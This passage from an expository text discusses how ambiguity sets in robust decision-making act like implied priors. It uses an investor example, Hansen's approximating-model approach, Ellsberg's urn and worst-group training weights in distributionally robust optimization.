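Even if the implied prior is not a belief, someone has to choose the ambiguity set, and that choice may determine the decision as much as a prior would. For the investor who buys the asset, a ball of radius η lowers the mean return to 1 − √(2η). Choosing a radius of 0.125 therefore has the same effect as choosing a mean of 0.5. With a radius of 0.5, the implied mean is zero and the investor buys nothing.

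Choosing the set takes less judgment when its exact endpoints don't affect the decision. The doctor without a test, for example, treats 80% of patients for any range of illness rates with 20% in its interior. The endpoints affect the decision when the least favorable value lies on the edge of the set, as it does for the investor.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that models with many priors raise the question of how to specify the set. They start from one approximating model and include only alternatives that are hard to distinguish from it with limited data. With four observations of the return, for example, the standard error of the mean is 0.5, so the investor could justify a radius of 0.125 as allowing for an error of that size. Choosing the approximating model is still a matter of judgment. They add that the standard Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a prior comes from either.

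A set of priors can also be easier to justify than any single prior in it. In Ellsberg's urn, we know from the ball counts that the chance of drawing black is between 0 and 2/3, but the only argument for choosing 1/3 is symmetry. Gilboa (2014) argues more generally in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that a rational person need not be a Bayesian.

In worst-group training, the weights may express priorities rather than uncertainty. In the earlier two-group example, the developer may know that the second group makes up exactly a tenth of the population, yet the robust prediction is optimal for a mixture in which it makes up 75%. These weights would be false as a belief about the population, but they can be a reasonable choice of how much each group's loss should count.

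Słowik and Bottou recommend calibration constants, which make such priorities explicit and let people debate what is acceptable separately from the optimization. They caution that no way of setting up a DRO problem guarantees acceptable results for every application, just as no training set is robust for every purpose. Developers can likewise examine the implied weights. In the two-group example, each person in the second group counts 27 times as much as each person in the first, and a developer can ask whether they would defend that ratio.
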